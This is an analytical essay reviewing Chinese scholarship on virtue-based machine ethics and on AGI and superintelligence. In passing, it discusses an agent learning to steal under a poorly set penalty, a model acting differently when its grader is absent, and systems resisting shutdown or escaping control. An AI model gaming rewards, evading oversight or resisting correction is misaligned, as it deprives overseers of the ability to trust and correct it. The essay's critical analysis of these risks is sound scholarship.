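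### Learning virtue in two steps

Wang's alternative comes from Aristotle, who compared acting well to medicine and navigation. A doctor or a ship's captain has no rule for every case and must do what suits the occasion. Aristotle thought people could still act well by imitating good people and by developing, through experience, the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires. Wang matches each of these to a kind of machine learning.

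1. **Imitation.** A neural network trains on many examples of situations paired with what a virtuous person did in them. It adjusts its internal weights until it can produce similar responses. Wang wants the machine to pick out for itself what is admirable in its models, and not to depend on a list of traits from a programmer.
2. **Practice.** The machine then uses reinforcement learning. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward that makes similar actions more or less likely in future. The qualities it picked up by imitation, such as honesty, courage and care, serve as its goals.

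Wang needs the practice stage because imitation only matches situations to actions, and no set of examples will cover every situation. Experience should help the machine detect both how a new situation resembles old ones and how it differs.

There was some evidence for the imitation stage when Wang wrote. Wiedeman and colleagues compared three ways of modelling moral decisions and found that a deep neural network could learn moral values from data without anyone specifying how those values were distributed. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean "evolved" a population of networks towards virtuous behaviour and tested them on a lifeboat dilemma, though Wang complains that they gave few technical details. Neither result shows that a network would act well in a situation unlike its training examples, and Wang's argument depends on this.

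### The pharmacy experiment

For the practice stage, Wang discusses an experiment in which Gu Tianlong and colleagues trained a software agent to buy prescription medicine. The agent could earn rewards in three ways:

- It gained 10 points for bringing the medicine home and lost 10 for failing to.
- It gained 10 for following a set path through the task and lost 10 for failing to.
- It gained or lost points for ethical conduct, which the researchers took mainly from China's code of daily behaviour for secondary school students and sorted into seven grades. Jumping the queue, attacking the pharmacist and stealing the medicine cost points. Helping an old person or returning excess change earned them.

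The agent learned to bring the medicine home while keeping to the ethical norms as far as possible.

Wang objects that the researchers fixed the ethical rewards beforehand, so the agent did not discover them through exploration, and that a fixed list will fail in complicated situations just as a list of duties does. Wang also points out that good conduct was only a side task, and that an agent whose main aim is to get the medicine may not always behave well.

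This could happen if, to use invented numbers, the penalty for stealing were 4 points. An agent with no money would then score 6 by stealing the medicine and −10 by going home without it, so it would learn to steal. A penalty of 30 would prevent the theft, but somebody would have to set every such number correctly.

Wang admits that the conflict between main and secondary goals is hard to solve. If the agent meets a dying person on the way to the pharmacy, saving that person should become the main goal, and the rewards have to change. Wang suggests adjusting them through "reward shaping" and cites an approach by Wu and Lin that uses it for ethics.

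Wang admits two further difficulties. The first is that a neural network may almost completely forget what it learned before when it learns something new, so a machine could lose one virtue while acquiring another. Researchers have proposed remedies, including protecting important connections in the network and replaying old examples. The second is opacity, because it is hard to know when to trust a system's moral decisions if nobody can see how it reaches them.

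### Who chooses the goals

Wang's own reward function has a simpler fault. It gives a positive reward to an action that brings the machine closer to a moral goal and a negative one to an action unrelated to any moral goal. Most everyday actions are unrelated to moral goals, so a robot would lose points for recharging its battery. The function also has no separate value for actions that work against the goal, so it does not distinguish wasting time from hurting someone. Giving zero for neutral actions and a penalty for harmful ones would easily fix this, but someone would then have to define harm.

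This is part of a larger problem. Wang criticises Gu's team for fixing the ethical rewards beforehand, and utilitarian learning systems for starting with fixed preferences. Wang's machine is supposed to get its rewards from its surroundings, but a pharmacy contains no reward signal for honesty. A programmer has to write code that assigns the rewards, or someone has to train another system to assign them, and either way people have decided what deserves a reward.

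People also have to choose the exemplars, because a machine that finds admirable traits for itself still needs some indication of whom to admire. Admirable people disagree. One doctor may tell a frightened patient the whole truth at once while another waits a day, and the goals of honesty and care do not determine which doctor the machine should copy. Wang hopes future machines will explore and shape their own moral goals. That would make them more adaptable, but it would also remove the main check on whether their goals were good.

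Learning by trial and error also has a drawback, because the errors affect people. A machine can make its mistakes in a simulation first, but its designers must then foresee which situations to simulate, and Wang's objection to top-down programs was that designers cannot foresee them.

A system that learns from many examples, as Wang proposes, may well handle an unfamiliar case better than one with a fixed list of four principles. But its designers still make moral choices, and these are harder to find in training data than in a written rule.

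### Written principles and rewards

Developers now train language models in roughly the order Wang proposed, first to imitate text and examples, and then with reinforcement learning. But some also use principles that people wrote in advance. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a constitution, a written statement of how Claude should act.

Wallach and Colin Allen had already proposed a hybrid form of virtue ethics for machines, partly top-down and partly bottom-up. Wang rejects the hybrid, arguing that top-down principles are detached from the situation. This seems too strict, because a machine could weigh a written principle as one consideration in a particular case without applying it mechanically.

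The practice stage has a different weakness because the reward depends on whatever person or program grades the machine's actions. A machine that earns rewards for honesty may learn to do whatever its grader scores as honest, even when the grader is mistaken. Aristotle would not have called such a machine virtuous, because he thought a virtuous person chooses good actions for their own sake. If machines only calculate, as Liu Wei argues, perhaps none could meet that standard. Whether or not Liu is right, a machine that optimises for its grader's scores may behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading it. Wang relies on practice to produce wisdom, but more practice may not cure this fault, because the same grader would still give the rewards.

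### Whether any moral theory can become an algorithm

In an article published in another journal in 2022, the year before Wang's, Xu Yingjin doubts that any of the main moral theories can guide a program that distributes resources such as medical care and education. Xu treats the trolley problem as an extreme case of distribution, in which the resource is a chance to live.

Xu starts with a utilitarian tram that saves the larger number of people. This is not really utilitarian, because one brilliant scientist might bring the world more happiness than five other people. But calculating future happiness would require knowing, for instance, whether the world was better off for having had Einstein, given both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The tram could instead measure how the public feels about each outcome. In a country full of extreme nationalists, it would then run over five enemy citizens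 to save one compatriot, because the public would prefer that outcome.

Xu argues against Rawls that people tied to a track cannot take part in a fair procedure because they cannot communicate with the driver and lack information about the situation. This objection does not apply to Leben's version, which requires only hypothetical agreement, so the victims do not need to vote.

Xu considers virtue ethics the easiest theory to compute, and imagines a society in which everyone wears a watch displaying a score for past conduct. The tram adds up the scores on each track and spares the higher total. Xu finds four problems with this:

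- Official scores can be wrong. Jean Valjean, the good-hearted convict in *Les Misérables*, would score far below the policeman who hunts him.
- People change. Zhou Chu, a violent young man in a famous Chinese story, reformed and became a hero. If he jumped in front of a tram to save five officials, a very fast system might raise his score above theirs, and would then conclude that he should not have jumped.
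- Families, schools, professions and states judge virtue differently, and only the most powerful institutions could afford to turn their own standards into a scoring system.
- Practical wisdom requires someone to be present and respond to the details, which a general formula for choosing victims rules out.

These are strong objections to scoring people, but Wang wants a machine to learn how to act, not to score anyone, and Xu's last point is close to Wang's own view. Xu also allows that a future general AI might acquire something like practical wisdom if it could perceive, remember, reason and empathise. So Xu has not shown that virtue ethics cannot be put into a machine at all. The argument about Einstein is also weaker than Xu wants, because people often make decisions using rough estimates of the consequences, and a program can do the same.

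Xu's remaining doubt is harder for Wang to answer. Even a machine with practical wisdom would have learned it from a particular culture and carry that culture's habits into its decisions. Wang's exemplars would have the same effect, and a company that sold one trained model worldwide would be exporting its choice of exemplars.

In *Distributed Moral Mechanism*, Cheng Haidong, Hu Xiaocong and Chen Fan (2024) think the whole debate concentrates too much on the individual machine. They divide existing methods into four kinds: implicit, top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. They argue that all four treat the machine as something that can carry out an external moral standard by itself. They would instead place the machine in a system of human and artificial agents, where moral norms develop through interaction and the participants share responsibility.

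Shared responsibility describes real accidents better than an account of one machine and its moral theory. If a shopping robot steals medicine, the engineers who set the penalty for theft, the company that sold the robot and the owner who sent it out without money may all be partly to blame. Li worries that a moral algorithm would make its supplier answerable for every crash. Luo and Mei reply that manufacturers take on more responsibility anyway as driving becomes automated. Dividing the blame could be fairer than either extreme, provided that each person's share is clear beforehand.

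Giving the machine a share of the blame is riskier. Unless it is a moral agent, a being that others can properly hold responsible, it cannot answer for what it did, and its makers and owners escape any blame assigned to it.

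## Four views of artificial general intelligence from September 2024

Wang Liang wanted a machine that could handle moral situations its designers had not foreseen. A machine that could handle unforeseen situations in every kind of task would be close to what most people mean by AGI. In September 2024, *Zhexue Dongtai* published articles on AGI by Liu Yongmou of Renmin University, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Duan Weiwen of CASS.

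Liu Wei's article is only six pages long and has seven references, which would suit a *bitan*. But the index records list no common title for the group, so nothing confirms that the editors planned a formal symposium, and there may have been a fifth contributor. Outside readers can see only the abstracts, which give each author's conclusions but little of the reasoning, so making the best case for each view requires filling in some of the steps.

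### What "general" means

Liu Yongmou argues that people talk about AGI in three ways. Technical experts have not agreed on how to define or measure it. Promoters exaggerate what it will do for society, which helps the industry grow but also causes problems. Humanities scholars imagine possible futures to criticise the technology and think about its risks. Liu calls the technical confusion a "nominalist dilemma", after nominalism, the view that things with the same general name may have nothing in common except the name.

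OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by comparing them with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks, and an "expert" AGI does as well as the top tenth. A machine that could do all office work but no nursing, farming or building might count as AGI under DeepMind's definition but not under OpenAI's.

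Liu advises policymakers to weigh all three kinds of talk carefully and find a path suited to China's conditions. This is sensible, but sorting claims by who makes them is only a start, because a claim can be true even if a company makes it to attract investors. A government can also require tests of particular dangerous abilities without defining AGI. Some risks have little to do with national conditions, since a system that escaped control in one country would endanger the others.

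Yan Hongxiu interprets the word "general" (通, *tong*, which also suggests passing through or connecting) in two ways. If it distinguishes AGI from AI built for one field, a general system must plan as a whole and perform in every domain. If it means likeness to human intelligence, developers should treat both intelligence and human biology as wholes. Yan wants performance rankings of AGI to cover metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and practical intelligence such as common sense.

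The case for including these is strong. A household robot might have data on every cleaning product on the market and still throw out a cake left to cool on the worktop. Its owner could add a rule about cakes, but the robot's next mistake would involve something else. Metacognition matters because a system that can't detect when a problem exceeds its abilities will be equally confident in its best and worst answers.

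Biology seems less necessary, since language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text, without a body or hand-written rules. Yan does allow for differences as well as similarities between human and machine intelligence, so the point about biology may apply only to people who want a close copy of the human mind.

Liu Wei is willing to define AGI, and sets three conditions:

1. It can perform an unlimited range of tasks, where present systems perform a limited number that people have defined.
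2. It finds tasks for itself in the situation around it.
3. Its own values drive it, whereas data drive present systems.

A care robot that met only the first condition could do whatever its owner asked. One that also met the second would notice without being asked that the owner had stopped eating, and one that met all three would do something about it because it cared. Researchers could test for the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to test. It also excludes a machine that could do everything people do but took its aims from its owner, even though most people would call that machine AGI.

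### Whether language models lead there

Duan Weiwen thinks large language models have opened a path to AGI because they can reflect the structure of the world and give insight into how people behave. Duan calls AI both a mirror of human intelligence and a synthetic intelligence made from human data. Training on text might have this effect because, to predict how a recipe or a quarrel continues, a model has to learn something about cooking or people.

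Duan had become more impressed by AI since calling it a "pseudo-subject" in 2017. In *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养* ("Cultivating Lifelong Creativity in the Age of Generative AI"), Duan and Yu Meng (2024) describe AI as a relatively independent creative subject and no longer a mere assistant. They cite research in which leading models scored among the top 1% of human responses on standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to generate many different ideas. Such tests typically ask for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick. They measure fluency reasonably well but are a poor guide to whether any of the ideas would work.

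Liu Wei thinks AGI cannot be achieved. He lists three obstacles: inadequate mathematical and physical tools; technical, biological and social bottlenecks; and the mismatch between facts and values. A machine can learn from data what people do, for example, without learning what they should do. In *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence*, Liu Wei (2022) had already described an "uncrossable boundary" between human and machine intelligence, because AI is logical and human intelligence is not necessarily so.

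But a machine built from logical parts need not behave logically. Weather forecasters simulate storms on ordinary computers, although there is nothing logical about a storm. Language models also run on ordinary computers, and they handle jokes, hints and half-finished sentences.

Liu's better argument depends on a pair of Chinese words made from the same two characters. *Jisuan* (计算) means calculation, and *suanji* (算计) means scheming or plotting. Liu Wei (2026) explains the difference in *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on Intelligence"), published in another journal. *Jisuan* follows fixed rules from known information to a predictable result. *Suanji* uses analogy, intuition and guesses about other people's motives when information is incomplete or the rules are unclear. A beginner at chess memorises openings, which is *jisuan*, and an experienced player develops a feel for the board, which is *suanji*.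 Liu complains in *Zhexue Dongtai* that present AI only does *jisuan*, and only in closed environments.

Several of his examples weaken his argument. He illustrates *suanji* with a medical system that predicts how a patient's illness will develop and a forecasting system that uses a climate model, but both are computer programs. The feel for the board is no longer unique to humans either. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, partly by using a neural network trained to evaluate positions without calculating the moves ahead.

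### Closed settings and the record of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether machines that only calculate can make discoveries. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected it to be 2. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper adds the matching lower bound and formalises the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

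Liu could reply that proving theorems is a clear case of formal calculation, but his own account of discovery makes this reply awkward. In his 2026 article he argues that Newton needed *jisuan* to work through the motions of the planets and *suanji* for the hunch about the falling apple. Einstein needed both the equations of relativity and the thought experiment about chasing a beam of light. If discovery takes both, then a system that makes discoveries has some of both. If calculation alone was enough to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, then a system limited to calculation can still do a great deal.

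Liu comes close to accepting this. He writes in one passage that current AI has studied only *jisuan*, but in a later one he credits deep-learning models with flexible *suanji* when they face new and unknown tasks. He finished revising the article in October 2025, so he was not responding to these proofs.

The proofs also fit poorly with Duan's image of the mirror. The models learned from human writing, but nobody had written down a proof that the exponent is 9/4, so the models did more than reflect what people already knew. This supports Duan's larger claim that language models opened a road to AGI.

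Mathematics is still a fairly closed setting, because its rules do not change while someone is working on a problem. Software is messier, because large programs are full of undocumented decisions and parts that break when someone changes something else. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do so, they have to find faults, decide what to fix first and recover from their own mistakes.

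Two parts of Liu's claim are not true of AI in late 2026. General-purpose models are not confined to a short list of tasks that people have defined, and they can work for long periods on problems whose details nobody has specified. They also partly meet his second condition, since they find smaller tasks within a larger one. In these cases, though, people chose the larger task, since Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis and an engineer wanted the program in a different language.

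Something like Liu's distinction between closed and open settings still holds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof and an engineer can test a program by running it, but nobody can check as quickly whether a school reform was wise or a novel is good. Reinforcement learning works best where a reliable score is available, so AI's faster improvement on verifiable tasks is unsurprising.

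But this gap differs from the one Liu describes. Sumner's program was hardly a closed environment, yet AI did well there because people could test the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their view doesn't support the idea of an uncrossable boundary.

Liu's positive proposal has held up better. He thinks the future of AGI lies in systems that join humans, machines and their environment, with machines processing data and people judging what matters. The rewriting of Bun fits this description, since an engineer supervised while the AI did most of the work. But if people hand over more of the judging as models improve, the partnership may be only a stage on the way to machines that work alone.

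### Whose values, and what to do first

None of this evidence shows that AI has values of its own, which is Liu Wei's third condition. A sceptic can say that the preferences a model learns in training belong to its developers, though people also get many of their values from parents and teachers, and we usually still consider those values their own. Liu needs a further test of ownership, such as whether a system would keep its values under pressure or revise them after reflection.

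It is also doubtful that anyone should want to meet this condition. A machine that chose its own tasks and followed its own values would be close to what Zhao Tingyang wants to prohibit, a machine that remakes the rules people gave it. Yan wants human needs to guide development, and warns against making technology inhuman in the name of progress. A machine that met Liu's condition would satisfy Yan only if its values happened to favour human needs, and Liu's abstract offers no way to ensure this. A system that can do any task but takes its goals from people would be more useful to most people and easier to correct.

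Duan disagrees with the others mainly about priorities, arguing that scholars should worry less about whether AI will harm people or confine human nature, and focus more on how to increase the plasticity of human intelligence, meaning its capacity to change and develop. There is a reasonable case for this, since fear alone doesn't help anyone decide what to do, and people who learn to work with AI will be better at noticing its mistakes. Like Yu, Duan wants people to develop their own creativity alongside AI and to understand both technology and the humanities.

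But a more adaptable public would not stop a dangerous system from escaping control. Society can also work on both education and safety, since different people can do each. If the two compete for attention, preventing an irreversible disaster should come first, because people can keep developing themselves once AI is safe but may not be able to after a disaster. Liu Yongmou's view is more useful here, since it treats imagined futures as a way to examine risks before they arrive.

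### Whether the road is continuous

Duan calls AGI a goal that developers can keep getting closer to, which suggests a fairly smooth road. Yang Qingfeng's 2025 article, which appeared in *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* ("Social Sciences in China"), attacks that picture. Yang describes a popular view on which AI climbs a ladder, from programmable computers through machine learning to instruction-tuned models, and passes from narrow AI to AGI and then to superintelligence. For Yang the path is more like a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. There are three kinds of crack:

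- **Technical:** AI changes from a tool into an agent.
- **Philosophical:** a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right, with knowledge that does not come from human bodily experience.
- **Ontological:** AI stops merely changing how people live and becomes a new kind of being that they have to live with.

Yang cites RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind, as evidence of the first. Its developers trained it on robot movements and on large amounts of images and text from the internet. It could then carry out instructions that were not in its robot training, such as choosing an object to use as an improvised hammer. Yang takes this as a sign that the machine was beginning to be a subject.

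RT-2 seems a better example of continuity. Its developers took a type of model that already answered questions about pictures and trained it to produce robot actions as well. The method built on earlier work, even though the new ability was surprising.

Yang could still be right about the consequences. Yang uses the comparison of boiling water, which heats gradually before it boils. Capability might likewise rise smoothly until a system could resist being switched off, at which point people's situation, including the risk they face, would change suddenly. On this reading, Duan and Yang don't really disagree, because Duan is describing the rise in capability and Yang is describing its effects.

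Yang's account of how people should respond to superintelligence is much weaker. Yang borrows the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's "leap of faith" and suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Abraham was prepared to kill his son because of that trust, so it is an alarming model for dealing with a machine. If nobody can check whether a superintelligence deserves trust, that is a good reason not to build one yet. Yang does present the article as speculation about possible futures, not as proof that superintelligence will arrive.

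A July 2026 report from Fudan University builds on this argument. Yang was part of the writing group, while Duan, Liu Yongmou and Yan were among the expert advisers. Advising on a report does not imply agreement with it, so its contents should not be taken as a change in the views these three published in 2024.

Yang and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), reject three assumptions they find in most work on AI risk: that AI develops continuously, that it falls into neat levels, and that it is a tool. They also redefine superintelligence as an AI that not only exceeds human abilities but also has first-person experience and self-awareness and knows how to preserve itself. Under this definition, Liu Yongmou's complaint about AGI also applies to superintelligence, since a machine could far outperform every human and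 still not qualify.

They call the new danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as taking place inside shared spaces such as families and nations. A person and an AI can also form such a space, which may change the person's feelings and judgement. Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself. His father sued Google. They argue that ordinary risk management cannot deal with such cases, because the harm arises from a relationship and nobody can calculate its probability.

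They are right to take emotional dependence seriously, but the case involved an existing chatbot, so it is poor evidence about superintelligence. Researchers can measure the risk by studying how often users become dependent or come to harm, as they do with gambling, and companies can train chatbots to drop a role-play and direct a person in crisis towards help. The writers also point to the European Union's trouble in producing standards for high-risk AI on time. This shows that standards are hard to write, but it would be a mistake to stop sorting systems by risk for that reason.

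Their remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, which an "ethicist AI" would help draw up. A monitoring system would watch for ethical friction, suspend any conflict it found, and leave the decision to human discussion. The system would use a four-valued logic. In the standard version, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so a program can record a contradiction without drawing absurd conclusions from it.

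Suspending an action until people have discussed it is a good rule for present systems, whose operators can usually enforce it. But a contract between people works partly because each side can penalise the other for breaking it, and humans might have no penalty that would deter a superintelligence. The human decision would then count only if the superintelligence chose to wait for it, and the contract was meant to guarantee that it would wait.
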